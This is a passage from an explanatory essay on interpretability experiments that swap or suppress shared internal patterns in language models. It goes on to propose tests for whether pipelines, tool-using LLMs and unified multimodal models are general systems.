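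When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers. Replacing this pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such replacements produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. This helps explain how a model can sometimes name the capital of the country that contains the Serengeti without first writing "Tanzania".

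Another experiment bears directly on the argument about fixed connections. The researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered all of them correctly for China, so the same pattern served several operations. In a larger set that also included months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best with countries and worst with numbers, possibly because the method doesn't find the patterns the model uses for numbers.

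They also suppressed the ten strongest of these patterns at each token. When they did this most heavily, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero, and its translation and summarisation became much worse. It still classified the mood of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The shared patterns seem to matter most when the model has to pass a result from one operation to another, and much less for routine work.

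The discovery doesn't establish that language models are organised as Fodor thought the mind was, with encapsulated modules around a general centre, because Gurnee and colleagues give no evidence of such modules. Their method finds only ideas that a single token can name. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, either because those layers contain nothing relevant or because the method misses what they contain. Nearly all the results come from Anthropic's models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of them on a model with public weights.

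Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, welcome the finding that language models have a global workspace, partly because the workspace appeared in training without anyone designing it. But they point out that it is spread over the same units that do everything else, whereas their own theory predicts that the brain has neurons specially suited to supporting a workspace.

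### Four tests for a modular system

To judge whether a system is general, it is more useful to ask what it can do with its parts than to count them. The same four questions apply to a fixed pipeline, an LLM with tools and a unified multimodal model.

**Can the system make combinations that nobody planned?** A fixed pipeline can't, because its order never changes. An LLM with tools can, though not reliably, as the long jobs in OSWorld 2.0 showed. The evidence for unified models is less clear. Wu and colleagues' network could work out an edit and then draw it, but it had trained on examples of that exact combination. A better test would be to teach a model to work out in words how a flat pattern folds into a cube, teach it separately to draw cubes, and then ask it to draw the folded pattern.

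One test of a system built from specialised parts is whether knowledge gained in one part improves another. In a pipeline, better captions can improve the pictures without teaching the drawing network anything. An LLM can likewise give an image editor better instructions without making it better at drawing. A unified model has the best chance of passing, but the results are mixed. Learning to write the code for pictures helped one network produce them, but models that learned new facts as text mostly failed to use them in pictures. Failing this test makes a system slower to learn, but it needn't stop the system from being general, just as a company can use both a chemist and an accountant even though the chemist's discoveries don't improve the accountant's skills.

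**Can the system adopt a new part without redesign?** Engineers can put a better drawing network into a pipeline if it takes the same input, but they would have to redesign the pipeline to add a new kind of tool. An LLM with tools is much more adaptable, since it can often use a new tool after reading a description, at least if the tool does a familiar kind of job. A unified model usually needs more training before it can use a new encoder or branch, but it could also call outside tools and adopt new ones as any other LLM does.

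HuggingGPT completed far fewer requests when a weaker language model controlled the same tools. That drop alone doesn't show that a system's breadth depends on its controller, since weakening any essential part will cause a drop. The pattern of failures is more informative. A weaker image editor should cause failures only in requests that involve editing, while a weaker controller should cause them in requests of every kind, especially those that need several steps. A fixed pipeline has no controller to replace, because its designers planned the steps in advance.

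A unified model has no separate controller to remove either. The closest equivalent to removing one is to suppress the model's shared internal patterns, as the Anthropic researchers did with Claude. If a model that also produces images could still name objects and draw simple scenes with those patterns suppressed, but could no longer draw an answer it had to work out first, its ability to combine the two skills would depend on those patterns.
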